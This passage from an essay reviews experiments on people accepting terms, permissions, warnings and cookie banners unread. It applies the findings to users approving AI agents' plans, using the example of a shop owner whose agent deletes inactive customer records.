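The terms contained two planted clauses. One let NameDrop share users' data with their employers and with the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service. The other had users agree to "immediately assign their first-born child to NameDrop". This clause also applied to students who had no children yet, since the wording that Sovern quotes on a consumer-law blog kept the agreement enforceable until 2050. 93% of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses. At most 10 or 11 people noticed them, according to Consumerist's *Study* (2016).

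Older people are more likely than younger people to tell pollsters that they read privacy policies, so they seemed a harder test of the claim that people accept terms unread. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a 2017 repeat of the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over from a commercial survey panel. The privacy policy now let NameDrop switch on the user's camera or microphone at any time without warning. It also let the company share data with the NSA, and with firms whose products might affect the user's chances of getting a job or a loan. The terms of service required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. Users without a spare kidney had to give a substitute, such as a hand, an eyeball or an ear.

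| | 543 students | 500 adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Mean time on the policy, among those who opened it | 73 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Time needed to read the policy | 29–32 minutes | 26–44 minutes |
| Mean time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Time needed to read the terms | 15–17 minutes | 16–27 minutes |
| Accepted the policy | 97% | 91.4% |
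| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |

When the researchers asked the 500 people what concerns they had, only four mentioned the kidney clause, one mentioned the camera and microphone, and nobody mentioned the NSA.

The older participants also answered questions about their habits, so what they said can be compared with what they did. The polls and browsing records don't allow this because they came from different people. The participants said they had spent more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they joined, but the few who opened NameDrop's policy spent a median of 24 seconds on it. A fortyfold difference is hard to believe, even if they took more care with Facebook.

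### Refusing without finding the clause

Most of the 83 people who refused the kidney terms probably hadn't read them carefully. Those who refused spent no longer on the terms than those who accepted, and at most four of them named the clause. In the student experiment, those who refused spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted. But about 38 students refused and no more than 11 noticed a planted clause, so most of the refusals there also had a cause other than noticing a clause.

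A little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose a share *f* of people find the clause and refuse because of it, and a share *b* of everyone else would refuse any terms of this sort. The refusal rate *R* is then

*R* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *b*, which gives *f* = (*R* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*).

The share of people who refused the kidney terms, *R*, is 16.6%. If nobody would have refused ordinary terms, 16.6% of people found the clause and refused because of it. That share falls to about 7% if 10% would have refused ordinary terms, and to below 1% if 16% would have. Researchers can measure *b*, the share who would refuse ordinary terms, by giving a second group the same terms without the clause, but Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch gave all 500 people the same text.

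The low end looks more likely. Of the 112 people who opened the privacy policy, 43 refused it, though almost nobody mentioned its planted clauses, so a fair number of people seem ready to refuse such documents on general grounds. However, four may be an undercount, because the question about concerns was open-ended and someone who took the kidney clause for a joke might not have listed it. Some of the 37 people who kept the terms open for five minutes or more may also have seen the clause without mentioning it.

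The missing comparison group would matter even more in a test of plan approval. Someone who refuses every plan catches every planted step but gets no work out of the agent. A good test therefore also includes harmless plans and counts how many of them people refuse. Studies that show a planted dangerous command to people testing a coding agent need harmless commands for the same reason.

### Nothing at stake, and a university in charge

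Participants in these experiments had little reason to read the terms. They were not going to use NameDrop, which the researchers presented as a site that needed testing. In the 2017 study, both buttons led to the next part of the survey. The two documents totaled 12,468 words and would have taken about 50 minutes to read, while the whole survey took people 23 minutes on average. A paid panel member who read everything would have worked roughly three times as long for the same fee.

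This weakens the experiment less than it might seem. People joining a real social network are also in a hurry and usually expect no harm from the terms. Participants in the 2017 study lost nothing by refusing, whereas a real service would have turned them away, so in that respect the artificial setting should have produced more refusals. Still, the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they believe a document could seriously harm them.

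Trust in the university is a more serious problem. Participants had just agreed to a consent form that the university had approved, and could reasonably assume that nothing on the following screens would hurt them. (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch don't report how long people spent on that form, although it was the only real agreement in the study.) Haun and Robinson argue in *Do You Agree?* that obedience to authority can contribute to ill-informed acceptance of online terms, and a researcher who asks people to sign up for a site has some authority over them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch concede that trust may have made people more willing to accept, but reply that it also affects people outside the laboratory, for example when a friend recommends a service.

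That reply defends the experiment's realism, but it doesn't show what people would do with a company they distrust. Better evidence comes from cases with no university involved. Consumerist mentions people in Britain who accepted a similar first-born clause in 2014 to get free WiFi. More importantly, the people in Bakos and colleagues' browsing records were shopping at home, and they hardly ever opened the license either.

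A third objection is that participants may have noticed the clause and known that no court would enforce it. Obar himself thinks it unlikely that NameDrop could have accepted children as payment. A student who knew this could read the clause and accept the terms without worrying about it, so researchers could not tell from her acceptance whether she had read them.

The reading times make this explanation unlikely for most participants. Half of the students left the terms within 14 seconds, and few of them could have found a particular clause in about 4,000 words in that time, let alone considered its legal force. Doubts about enforcement also seem to be rare. When Plaut and Bartlett asked students why they didn't read online agreements, only 0.7% of the non-readers said that the agreements couldn't be enforced against them. Non-readers put the chance that a court would enforce an agreement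 at 56%, though they had ordinary terms in mind and would presumably have given a lower figure for a clause demanding a kidney.

So the conclusion that hardly anyone reads long terms when signing up holds despite all three objections. The popular version of the first study is wrong, though. Consumerist's headline says 98% of us sign away our first-born, but that figure is the share of participants who missed the clause. The share who accepted the terms was 93%, and none of them faced a real choice about a child.

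An absurd clause puts the right answer beyond dispute, because nobody can argue that a social network is worth a kidney. Another drawback, though, is that such a clause is easy to recognise once a reader reaches it. The shop owner's step eight, deleting inactive customers, looks like ordinary housekeeping, so she could read every word of the plan and still approve it. She would pass a test with a kidney clause and still lose her warranty records. Planted steps in an experiment on plans therefore need to look like mistakes an agent might make.

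### Changing what people expect to find

The NameDrop experiments measure how few people read, but give only hints about the reason. Plaut and Bartlett (2011), in *Blind Consent?*, went further by asking people for their reasons and then trying to change them. In the first of two studies, they showed 182 undergraduates a printout of the iTunes terms and asked how they usually dealt with such agreements. Nearly nine in ten called themselves non-readers. The commonest explanations among those who did little or no reading were:

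- the agreements are too long (31%);
- they all say the same thing (30%);
- there is no choice but to accept (23%);
- they are irrelevant (19%);
- simple apathy (19%).

Some students gave more than one reason, and only 7% complained that the agreements were incomprehensible. These answers don't prove much by themselves, since 28% of the students who did some reading also said the agreements are all alike. People may also invent respectable reasons for a habit. One of Obar's participants said of skipping terms, "I often do this without even realizing it."

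For the second study, Plaut and Bartlett built a music website and told students they were testing how easy it was to use. Before the terms appeared, each student saw one of six notes, chosen at random. Five addressed a particular belief, and the sixth was a standard request to read carefully. The terms were either a long document almost identical to Apple's or a short bulleted list with a link to the full text. Afterwards the students took a 14-question quiz on what they had agreed to, on which guessing would earn about 43%.

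| Note shown before the terms | Long terms: mean seconds | Long terms: quiz score | Short terms: mean seconds | Short terms: quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | 57% | 45 | 66% |
| Over 80% of users read them carefully | 57 | 58% | 52 | 71% |
| They affect your legal rights | 60 | 53% | 51 | 70% |
| "It's not the usual yada, yada" | 101 | 57% | 64 | 68% |
| You can modify them | 66 | 60% | 51 | 66% |
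| Google owns the site | 27 | 57% | 63 | 73% |

The "yada, yada" note nearly tripled the time students spent on the long terms, but their quiz scores didn't change. People evidently learn very little from an extra minute with several thousand words of legal text. The short version raised scores by about 12 percentage points overall, although students spent slightly less time on it than on the long version.

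Plaut and Bartlett conclude that people skip terms mainly because they expect to learn nothing new and to have no say, and that they will make some effort when they expect otherwise. The evidence is reasonable but thin. Each combination of note and length had only 17 to 27 students, and reading times varied so much that a few diligent readers could change an average substantially. The notes about other users and about Google had no statistically significant effect. Plaut and Bartlett also warn that an unfamiliar presentation may attract attention only because it is new. If every agent plan opened with a promise that it wasn't the usual boilerplate, users would presumably soon stop believing it.

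The music site's terms contained no planted clause, so accepting them was not a mistake, and the 5% of students who declined had not necessarily chosen better. The quiz had right answers, but it measured what students learned, not whether they chose well. Still, the refusals look more deliberate than those in the NameDrop study of older adults. All 13 students who declined said they had read the terms, several objected to the sharing of their personal information, and 10 had seen the short version.

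Nobody declined when the site offered a chance to modify the terms. Nine of the 38 students in that group changed something, and five of those nine stopped the site from sharing their data. (The paper's discussion puts the share who modified the terms at about half, which doesn't match its results.) This is encouraging for plan approval, where the user can normally edit a step without giving up the job. But only about a quarter of these students changed the terms, even though they knew they could.

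### About a minute, whatever the length

Steinfeld (2016), in *I agree to the terms and conditions*, used eye-tracking equipment to study how people read a privacy policy. Unlike a page timer, this equipment records where on the screen someone looks. According to Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's summary of the experiment, one group of 64 people saw a checkbox with a link to the policy, and almost 80% of them ticked the box without opening the link. The other group was shown the policy by default and spent close to a minute on it.

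An ordinary reader could get through more than half of Steinfeld's 451-word policy in a minute. The older NameDrop participants who opened its policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it, enough to read about 4% of its 7,727 words. Other studies found similar times. Plaut and Bartlett's students spent an average of 59 seconds on the long terms and 55 on the short ones, and Marotta-Wurgler's shoppers spent a median of 65 seconds on a page that displayed an entire license.

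People may therefore spend about a minute on a document of this kind, however long it is. That is a guess from a few dissimilar studies, and the averages overstate the typical reading time because a few slow readers raise them. The median reading time for NameDrop's terms was 14 seconds among the students and 32 seconds among the older adults. People who know that a machine is tracking their eyes may also read more carefully than they would at home.

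If the guess is roughly right, a plan's length matters a great deal. In one minute at 250 words a minute, a user could read about 60% of a 400-word plan but only a sixth of a 1,500-word one. In half a minute she would read less than a third of the shorter plan, and if she started at the top she could easily stop before step eight.

*Designing for Understanding*, a more recent eye-tracking study, compared a privacy policy in three layouts: continuous text, sections readers could open and close, and the same sections with a short preview of each. The layout affected how people moved through the policy and how they distributed their attention, and previews made their reading more efficient. But changing the layout did not consistently improve understanding, which depended closely on how long people kept their attention on the text.

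## Experiments on repeated prompts, overload and shorter notices

Participants in the NameDrop and music-site experiments each saw one set of terms once. People who use agents may see dozens of requests a day, nearly all harmless, so habituation could reduce their attention further. Researchers have looked for habituation to consent dialogs, app permissions and security warnings. They have also tried shorter notices, better timing and screens that are hard to dismiss unread.

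### A question that looks like a contract

In one of the largest experiments, reported in *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They tested twelve versions of the dialog, combining two options for each of two features with three options for a third.

Users were more likely to accept a dialog the more it resembled a license agreement. They were less likely to agree when the request was polite or the button wording suggested that the decision was voluntary. The effect of politeness was surprising because social psychologists usually find that it makes people more likely to agree. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness did help slightly, but that this was outweighed because people had learned to accept anything that looked like a license agreement, and the polite versions looked less like one. According to a passage that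 Sauro quotes, more than half of the users answered in under eight seconds. The median in his own installation logs was similar, at six seconds.

The sample is large, and these people were using their own computers for their own purposes. But the habit itself is an inference, since Böhme and Köpsell varied the dialog and not the number of license agreements each person had seen before. Another possible explanation is that some people refused because they understood the question better, since a button that points to a voluntary decision also reminds users that they can say no.

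If the habit explanation is right, people can be habituated to a screen they have never seen. A new user of an agent may have been clicking through license agreements for twenty years, and she may treat the agent's first plan the same way if the screen looks similar.

### Permissions on Android phones

The older consent screen most like an agent's plan is probably the list of permissions that Android phones used to show before installing an app. The list was short and specific to the app, and the user had to accept all of it or cancel. Each entry had a category in large type, such as "Services that cost you money", with a more exact label below it, and users could tap the entry for details.

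Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied this screen in two ways. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. When asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% included permissions in their answer. A month later the researchers met 25 people in a coffee shop and had them install a coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were doing. Nobody mentioned security until later in the interview. The researchers excluded one participant who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the list was there, and ten were unaware of it.

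The two studies agree closely, but an estimate based on four out of 24 people is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 37%. The agreement is still useful because the survey relied on memory, while the interviews relied on observation.

Some participants showed signs of habituation. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to look and had stopped. Another participant had once worried about apps that asked for her location, but stopped worrying because so many did. About 90% of apps asked for at least one permission, so the screen did little to separate suspicious apps from ordinary ones. Two people had never read it because they took it for legal terms, which fits Böhme and Köpsell's explanation. This evidence comes from a handful of recollections, and people may not know why they stopped looking at something.

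Looking at the list didn't guarantee understanding it. The survey included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. On average people got 21% of the questions right, although 53% of their answers included at least one correct option.

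Some of the mistakes probably came from the large headings. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 35% knew it let the app place calls. An agent's plan could mislead people in the same way if it grouped its steps under headings such as "Clean up records". A hurried reader might take step eight of the shop owner's plan to mean cleaning up records.

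About a fifth of the people interviewed, however, understood the permissions reasonably well, and a fifth could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews. That is plausible for apps, since 71% of those surveyed had looked at reviews before their last download, and six of the 25 people interviewed had learned about permissions from reviews of some kind. It would work less well for plans, because thousands of people install the same app, but the agent wrote the shop owner's plan for her alone and nobody else will review it.

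### Attention over days and weeks

Experiments that repeat the same warning and measure how people's responses change give better evidence of habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing of a warning and kept falling with further viewings. It fell less for polymorphic warnings, which changed their appearance each time.

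Less brain activity need not mean worse decisions, because people also need less effort to recognise something familiar. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore reports a field experiment as well as a brain-scanning and eye-tracking study. In the scanning study, which lasted a five-day working week, attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered overnight. In the field experiment, people installed apps on their phones for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

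In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) tested how repeating a dialog affects people's chance of catching a change in it. Participants responded to the same dialog repeatedly until the text in one field changed and called for a different response. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was about three times as high after few repetitions as after many.

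Someone who approves plans is in a similar situation. Each plan has different text, but the heading, the numbered list and the "Approve" button stay the same, and the first step may well be a backup every time, so plans could become as monotonous as a fixed warning. In the experiment, too, only one line of a familiar box changed, and people who had often seen the box tended to miss the change.

An experiment on cookie banners found no effect of repetition. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, had 563 Americans install a browser extension that displayed its own cookie banners and passed people's choices on to the websites where it could. During a week of ordinary browsing, half the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes and half at most once an hour. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%. The two groups accepted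 cookies and closed banners about equally often, and the results were precise enough to exclude an effect larger than 7%.

Farronato and colleagues caution that 53% and 30% may be too close to reveal fatigue. Both groups saw many banners and, judging by the brain scans, much of the decline may come within the first few viewings. Cookie choices are also hard to use as a measure of attention. Most of these participants seem to have wanted to accept cookies, so someone who had stopped paying attention would usually click the same button as someone who had thought about it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues avoided this problem by making the habitual response wrong.

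The result is still a useful warning for designers of agents. Halving the number of permission prompts may not make the user any more attentive if she still sees fifty a day.

### Warnings that most people heeded

By 2013 many security researchers assumed that people ignore browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in May and June of that year. They counted how often people clicked through a warning to reach the page behind it.

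In both Firefox and Chrome, people clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and about phishing, in which a fake site tries to steal a password. They clicked through about a third of Firefox's warnings that a site's security certificate was faulty, but about 70% of Chrome's.

Several things separate the warnings that people heeded from the ones they dismissed:

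- **False alarms.** Most certificate errors come from a careless website owner and do no harm, while a site on the browser's list of malicious pages usually belongs there. People who had ignored certificate warnings before had mostly been right to.
- **Repetition.** Firefox by default remembered that a user had accepted a faulty certificate and didn't ask again about the same site. Chrome did ask again, so its users had more practice in dismissing the warning.
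- **Effort.** Getting past a certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox.
- **Interruption.** These warnings filled the whole page and advised the user to leave. She couldn't get to the site without doing something about them.

The records aren't enough to determine how much each of these contributed, because the two browsers differed in several ways at once and their users may have differed too. They also aren't evidence that people understood the warnings they heeded. Going back was the easy option, and a user who left an infected page may have just pressed the most prominent button.

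Even so, these figures show that people do not click through everything. Someone who skips every license agreement may still stop when her browser warns that a site will attack her computer. Most people rarely see such a warning, and it contains a single claim that is usually true.

An agent's permission prompt normally has few of these advantages. It appears during ordinary work, nearly every action that requires approval is harmless, and the prompt contains no advice. Refusing also stops a job the user asked for, whereas someone turned away from one website can often find what she wants on another. So a rare prompt about a dangerous action should get more attention than a routine one, but it might not work as well as a malware warning.

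### Shorter notices and better timing

A notice could also fail because it is too long or arrives at the wrong moment. *Noticing Notice* (Good, Grossklags and colleagues, 2007) tested both possibilities with programs that contained spyware. The makers of such programs often disclosed the spyware in the license agreement, but people installed them anyway. In an experiment with 222 people, showing a short summary before installation, in addition to the full agreement, significantly reduced the number of installations. When the summary came after installation, a significant number of people removed the program.

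So a summary can change what people do, even after they have installed a program. But many participants installed the programs despite the summary and later said they regretted it. Either they hadn't taken in the summary or they had wanted the program more at the time than they did afterwards.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, asked people for sensitive personal information and gave them privacy notices in different forms, some of which followed the best available advice on simplification. The simpler notices had little or no effect on how well people understood the terms, what they expected their privacy rights to be, or how much they were willing to disclose.

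The two results needn't conflict. The summaries in the spyware experiment contained alarming information about a program people could easily do without. A simplified privacy notice mostly repeats what people already assume, that the company collects and uses data. Plaut and Bartlett's result falls somewhere in between. Students given bulleted terms scored higher on a quiz but still got about three in ten answers wrong.

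This suggests that a summary of an agent's plan helps if it includes the surprising step. "I'll back up your list, tidy it and send the offer" is shorter than the twelve steps but leaves out the deletion. The one fact the shop owner needs fits in an even shorter summary: "This plan permanently deletes 138 customers." But whatever writes the summary has to identify which step would surprise her.

A notice shown after installation worked because people could still uninstall the software. An agent could similarly show the user a list of the records it has deleted and keep them for a month so that the user can restore them.

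### Making people look at the right line

Another approach keeps the dialog but makes part of it hard to skip. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) tested attractors, which are changes to a dialog that draw attention to the information that matters most for the decision. Some were purely visual, such as highlighting. Others temporarily blocked the risky option, for instance until the user had interacted with the most important text.

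In two of their experiments, people doing a task on a website saw a dialog that looked like their own computer's dialog for installing extra software. Those who saw the blocking versions were significantly less likely to ignore signs that the software might be harmful. In a third experiment, the researchers repeated a dialog until people were used to it, then put important information into a field that had previously been useless. People with a blocking version were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with the ordinary dialog.

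In the 2014 experiment, which built on this one, people who had seen the dialog many times caught the change about as often as people who had seen it only a few times when the dialog used either of two attractors. Both forced people to interact with the text itself. With some of the other attractors, repetition still reduced the share who noticed.

Making people scroll is a weaker version of the same idea. Guo and Wei call careful movement through a text "performative scrolling" when it looks like reading but is mainly a ritual before accepting. If the "Approve" button works only after a user reaches the bottom of a plan, the user may scroll there without reading it. The blocking attractors were better because users had to deal with the particular words that mattered.

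But they depended on the researchers knowing which words mattered. In a software dialog, the important words may be the publisher's name. In the shop owner's plan, the important part is step eight, but only because of the warranties, which neither the agent nor the designer of the screen knows about. A designer can still pick out kinds of step more likely to do lasting harm, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. But a delay on every deletion would soon become routine for someone who deletes things all day.

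### Cookie banners and refusal without reading

Cookie banners ask visitors whether a website may store small files on their devices, often to track them for advertising. European law requires consent for tracking cookies, so researchers can study many real decisions about consent. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three field experiments run over four months with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. The researchers varied the banner's position, the number of choices and the nudges towards one answer. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen. They were also more willing to accept tracking when the banner offered a plain yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

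That second result is relevant to the choice between approving a plan and approving its steps. If the same pattern held for agents, a user who had to tick each of twelve steps would approve fewer of them than a user with one button for all twelve. She wouldn't necessarily have picked out the bad ones, because she might just have got tired of ticking.

Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, more clearly separated the decision from the reading. They asked people in Britain for their first impressions of eight news sites, each of which opened with a cookie request. In the first experiment, with 228 people, some of the requests used dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors towards agreeing. "Agree" was already selected, its button was blue, or refusing took an extra click through "Manage options". The text mentioned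 no benefit from being tracked, so there was little reason to agree, but people agreed to 93.8% of the requests. The steering made no clear difference, because people also agreed without it.

The second experiment, with 255 people, reversed the same three designs to favour refusal, creating what the researchers call bright patterns. Agreement fell to 53.2%. Selecting "Do Not Agree" in advance doubled the odds of refusal, and hiding "Agree" behind an extra click multiplied them by about two and a half. Colour had no notable effect.

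Reading hardly changed between the two experiments. People said they had not read the request at all in 40.3% of cases in the first experiment and 40.0% in the second, and that they had read it completely in 10.1% and 11.8%. They answered after visiting all eight sites, so the figures are approximate, and people may have exaggerated how much they read. But exaggeration could hide a large change in reading only if it differed between the experiments.

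People also remembered their own choices less accurately in the second experiment, getting 15.3% wrong compared with 2.6% in the first. But someone who remembered nothing and always guessed "Agree" would have been wrong 46.8% of the time in the second experiment and 6.2% in the first. Compared with guessing, memory was slightly better in the second experiment, so the higher error rate probably doesn't reflect a loss of attention.

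Bright patterns therefore changed people's decisions, but reading accounted for almost none of the change. In the formula used for the kidney clause, they raised *b*, the share of people who would refuse anything of this sort, with no sign that they raised *f*, the share who refuse because they have found the problem. That may be acceptable for tracking, since visitors lose little by refusing, but an agent's user who refused a plan this way would lose work she wanted.

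In both experiments, people felt slightly more in control when the design hid one option behind "Manage options", although this made the option harder to choose. Graßl and colleagues suggest that the words gave a feeling of control. An "Advanced settings" link on a plan screen might similarly reassure users who never open it.

Farronato and colleagues tested similar designs during people's own browsing. With a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies on 61% of sites, rejected them on 14% and closed the banner without choosing on 22%. Hiding the reject option lowered rejection by 9.4 percentage points. Hiding the accept option lowered acceptance by 43 points but raised rejection by only 9, because most of the people who would have accepted closed the banner instead.

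Each website decides what happens when a visitor closes a cookie banner, and most American sites treat closing it as acceptance. Yet 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner rejects cookies. Many of the people whom the design had steered away from accepting were therefore tracked anyway, and some of them thought they had refused. Designers of agents face the same problem when a user closes a plan window or lets a prompt time out. If she means no and the agent takes it as yes, the agent may carry out a plan she meant to reject, however carefully she read it.

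Colour and order again made little difference. Putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by only 3.8 points, and greying out the other options did not raise it further.

### Reading, understanding and deciding

These remedies changed different things, and the next table sorts them accordingly. A dash means that the result isn't about that outcome.

| Remedy | Reading or attention | Understanding | Decision |
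|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that change appearance (Vance and colleagues) | Declined more slowly | – | Heeded for longer |
| Short summary before installation (Good and colleagues) | – | – | Fewer installations, but much regret |
| Simplified privacy notice (Ben-Shahar and Chilton) | – | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Blocking the button until the user deals with the key text (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | More people noticed a change | – | More informed decisions |
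| Designs that favour refusal (Graßl and colleagues) | Unchanged | – | Agreement at 53%, against 94% with designs that favour agreeing |
| Hiding the accept option (Farronato and colleagues) | – | Many misjudged what closing does | Far fewer accepted, but most closed the banner |

Felt and colleagues organise their study around the psychologist Michael Wogalter's model of warnings, in which a user must notice a warning, understand it, believe it and care about it before it can affect what she does. If a warning fails at any of these stages, the later ones don't matter, and fixing one stage achieves little if the next still fails.

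In the Android survey, about 17.5% of people said they had looked at permissions, and those people got 30.3% of the quiz questions right. Multiplying the two suggests that for a typical permission, about 5% of users had looked at the screen and knew exactly what that permission allowed. The other 82.5% got only 18.6% of the questions right. If a redesign made everyone look, the share would therefore rise to about 21%, and most users would still not fully understand the permission, unless looking also taught them something.

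Improving only the explanations would also do little. If the 17.5% who looked had understood everything, the share would have been 17.5%.

Users who understand what an app does may still reasonably accept it because they want the app. Someone who knows that a coupon app reads her location may accept this in return for coupons from nearby shops. Researchers who count only refusals would record her as a failure. Similarly, 61% of people accepted cookies on a neutral banner, and Farronato and colleagues think that most of them meant to.

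Decisions can also improve without better understanding. A default that refuses a harmful option protects people who read nothing, provided that whoever sets it knows what they would want. That is easier to know for cookies than for agents' plans. Among the few people in the American study who accepted only some kinds of cookie, 83% allowed those for preferences and functionality and 7% allowed those for advertising, so a single default would suit most of that group. But whether to approve a plan to delete inactive customers depends on the business.

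Farronato and colleagues also calculated the value of replacing banners with a single browser setting. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each neutral banner and visited 53 different sites a week. If every site showed one, they would spend about six and a half minutes a week on banners, worth $4 at the average American wage. A single browser setting would benefit the average user by $3.70 a week more than the best possible banners. Even people whose preferences varied from site to site would gain, because they valued the time saved more than the chance to choose each time. The advantage would disappear only if people could deal with a banner in 0.64 seconds.

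The equivalent for agents is a standing rule, such as "never delete customer records" or "always allow backups". It saves more time than a browser setting, since agents can ask far more than 53 questions a week. But the calculation assumes that a wrong answer does limited harm. This is a fair assumption for cookies, but not for a broad permission that turns out to cover the warranty holders. Standing rules make most sense for allowing actions that are easy to undo and forbidding actions the user would never want.

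### Predictions for agents

The experiments suggest that people will scrutinize agents' requests less when they receive many of them, when the requests resemble screens they already accept by habit, and when they see no consequence. People will probably pay more attention to requests that are rare and describe exactly what is at stake. Permission prompts in a busy coding session meet nearly all the conditions for low scrutiny, and researchers have since tested whether users catch fewer dangerous commands as such a session goes on.

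Plans should hold a user's attention better than prompts because they come less often. Suppose a user answers 100 prompts a day, of which one in 500 is bad, and approves five plans a day, of which one in 100 is bad. She meets a bad prompt once every working week, after approving about 499 good ones, and a bad plan once every four working weeks, after approving about 99 good ones. Both numbers are enough to form a habit, judging by how early attention declined in the laboratory, so plans may have less of an advantage than their lower frequency suggests. The overnight recovery of attention that Vance and colleagues found would help most when requests come in bursts, such as a hundred prompts on Monday and none until Thursday.

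Designers partly control how much a plan resembles a license agreement. A plan in a scroll box above an "I agree" button looks like one, and Böhme and Köpsell's result implies that people will treat it that way. A layout that changed with every plan might hold attention for longer, but it would annoy people trying to compare this month's plan with last month's.

Familiarity with the company may matter too. Participants in the American study were about 3 percentage points more likely to accept cookies from a site they had heard of, and another 7 points more likely if they normally visited it. They were less likely to accept cookies on political, government and adult sites. By analogy, users would probably approve an agent's plans more readily as they get used to it, and more cautiously when the job involves money or health records.

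Specificity is the most promising of these features, because it doesn't depend on asking less often. "Services that cost you money" misled people about what an app could do, and "tidy customer records" could similarly mislead the shop owner. If the step gave the number of customers it would delete and a few of their names, she might recognise a man who bought a boiler from her three years ago and remember his warranty.

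The lack of immediate consequences is harder to fix. A user who approves a bad step often sees nothing go wrong at the time. The shop owner's list looks tidier, the offer goes out, and the agent reports success. The first warranty holder may not call for months. By then the owner will have approved hundreds of other plans, and she may not connect his missing record with the step she approved.

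## Why people agree unread, and which reasons apply to agent plans

A shop owner who approves her agent's plans without reading them may be choosing sensibly, because checking a plan takes time and most plans contain nothing she would refuse. According to Plaut and Bartlett, legal scholars tend to explain unread contracts the same way, saying that people skip the text because they expect reading it to take more effort than it is worth.

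### When reading pays

On this account, reading pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the text contains something the reader would refuse, *q* is the chance that she catches it by reading and that refusing then helps, *L* is the loss she avoids, and *c* is the cost of reading. The numbers below are invented. They are based on valuing the reader's time at $30 an hour, with ten minutes to read the contract and three to read the plan.

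| | *p* | *q* | *L* | Gain from reading | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 0.01 | 0.2 | $100 | $0.20 | $5.00 |
| Plan | 0.02 | 0.5 | $200 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Plan from an agent that errs a tenth as often | 0.002 | 0.5 | $200 | $0.20 | $1.50 |

The contract is far from worth reading, because one contract in four would have to contain an objectionable clause to justify ten minutes' reading. The chance *q* is low because the reader may not recognise a harmful clause, and because refusing often means going without the service or finding the same clause in a competitor's contract. The plan in the second row is worth reading as long as more than 1.5% of plans contain a bad step.

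In the third row the agent has improved so much that a sensible user stops reading. Her expected cost per plan, counting both her reading time and the damage from steps she misses, falls from $3.50 to $0.40. The agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, but she suffers a fifth as many because she no longer catches any. When she read the plans, she caught half of the bad steps, so 1% of plans did damage. Now 0.2% do. In a million plans, users would still approve 2,000 that do damage.

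A small improvement in the agent's plans near the break-even point can increase the damage. If the share of bad plans falls from 1.6% to 1.4%, reading is no longer worth the user's time, and once she stops, the share of plans that do damage rises from 0.8% to 1.4%. She is still slightly better off because she saves the reading time. Her customers save no time, so they are worse off if some of the damage falls on them.

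The owner can also read a plan more or less carefully. The full check of the twelve-step plan against the shop's records, described earlier, took about 22 minutes, or $11 of her time. Even if a check like that raised *q* to 0.9, it would gain her only $3.60 with the less reliable agent. A quick read is therefore the better choice under the formula, though it could easily miss step eight. Some plans still deserve more attention than the average suggests. A plan that could cost her $2,000 is worth three minutes of her time even with the reliable agent, provided she has some way to identify it.

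The biggest gap in the model is the assumption that she knows *p*. Someone who doesn't read plans can learn it only from the harm she notices. Suppose she has approved 300 plans and nothing has gone wrong. If she would have noticed any harm, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of plans are bad, which is low enough to stop reading. But if only one bad plan in five causes harm she can trace to it, the same 300 approvals are compatible with a rate of 5%, at which reading is clearly worthwhile.

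### Beliefs about what reading would gain

The main reasons that Plaut and Bartlett's students gave for not reading fit this account. Longer agreements take more effort to read, and people who think that agreements are all alike, or that they have no choice but to accept, expect to gain little from reading them. Plaut and Bartlett list three more beliefs that would lower the expected benefit: courts will strike out anything onerous, the terms are generally fair, and reputable companies have no reason to use unreasonable ones. They also considered the belief that nobody else reads agreements, which is more a rule of thumb than a judgement about whether reading is worth the effort.

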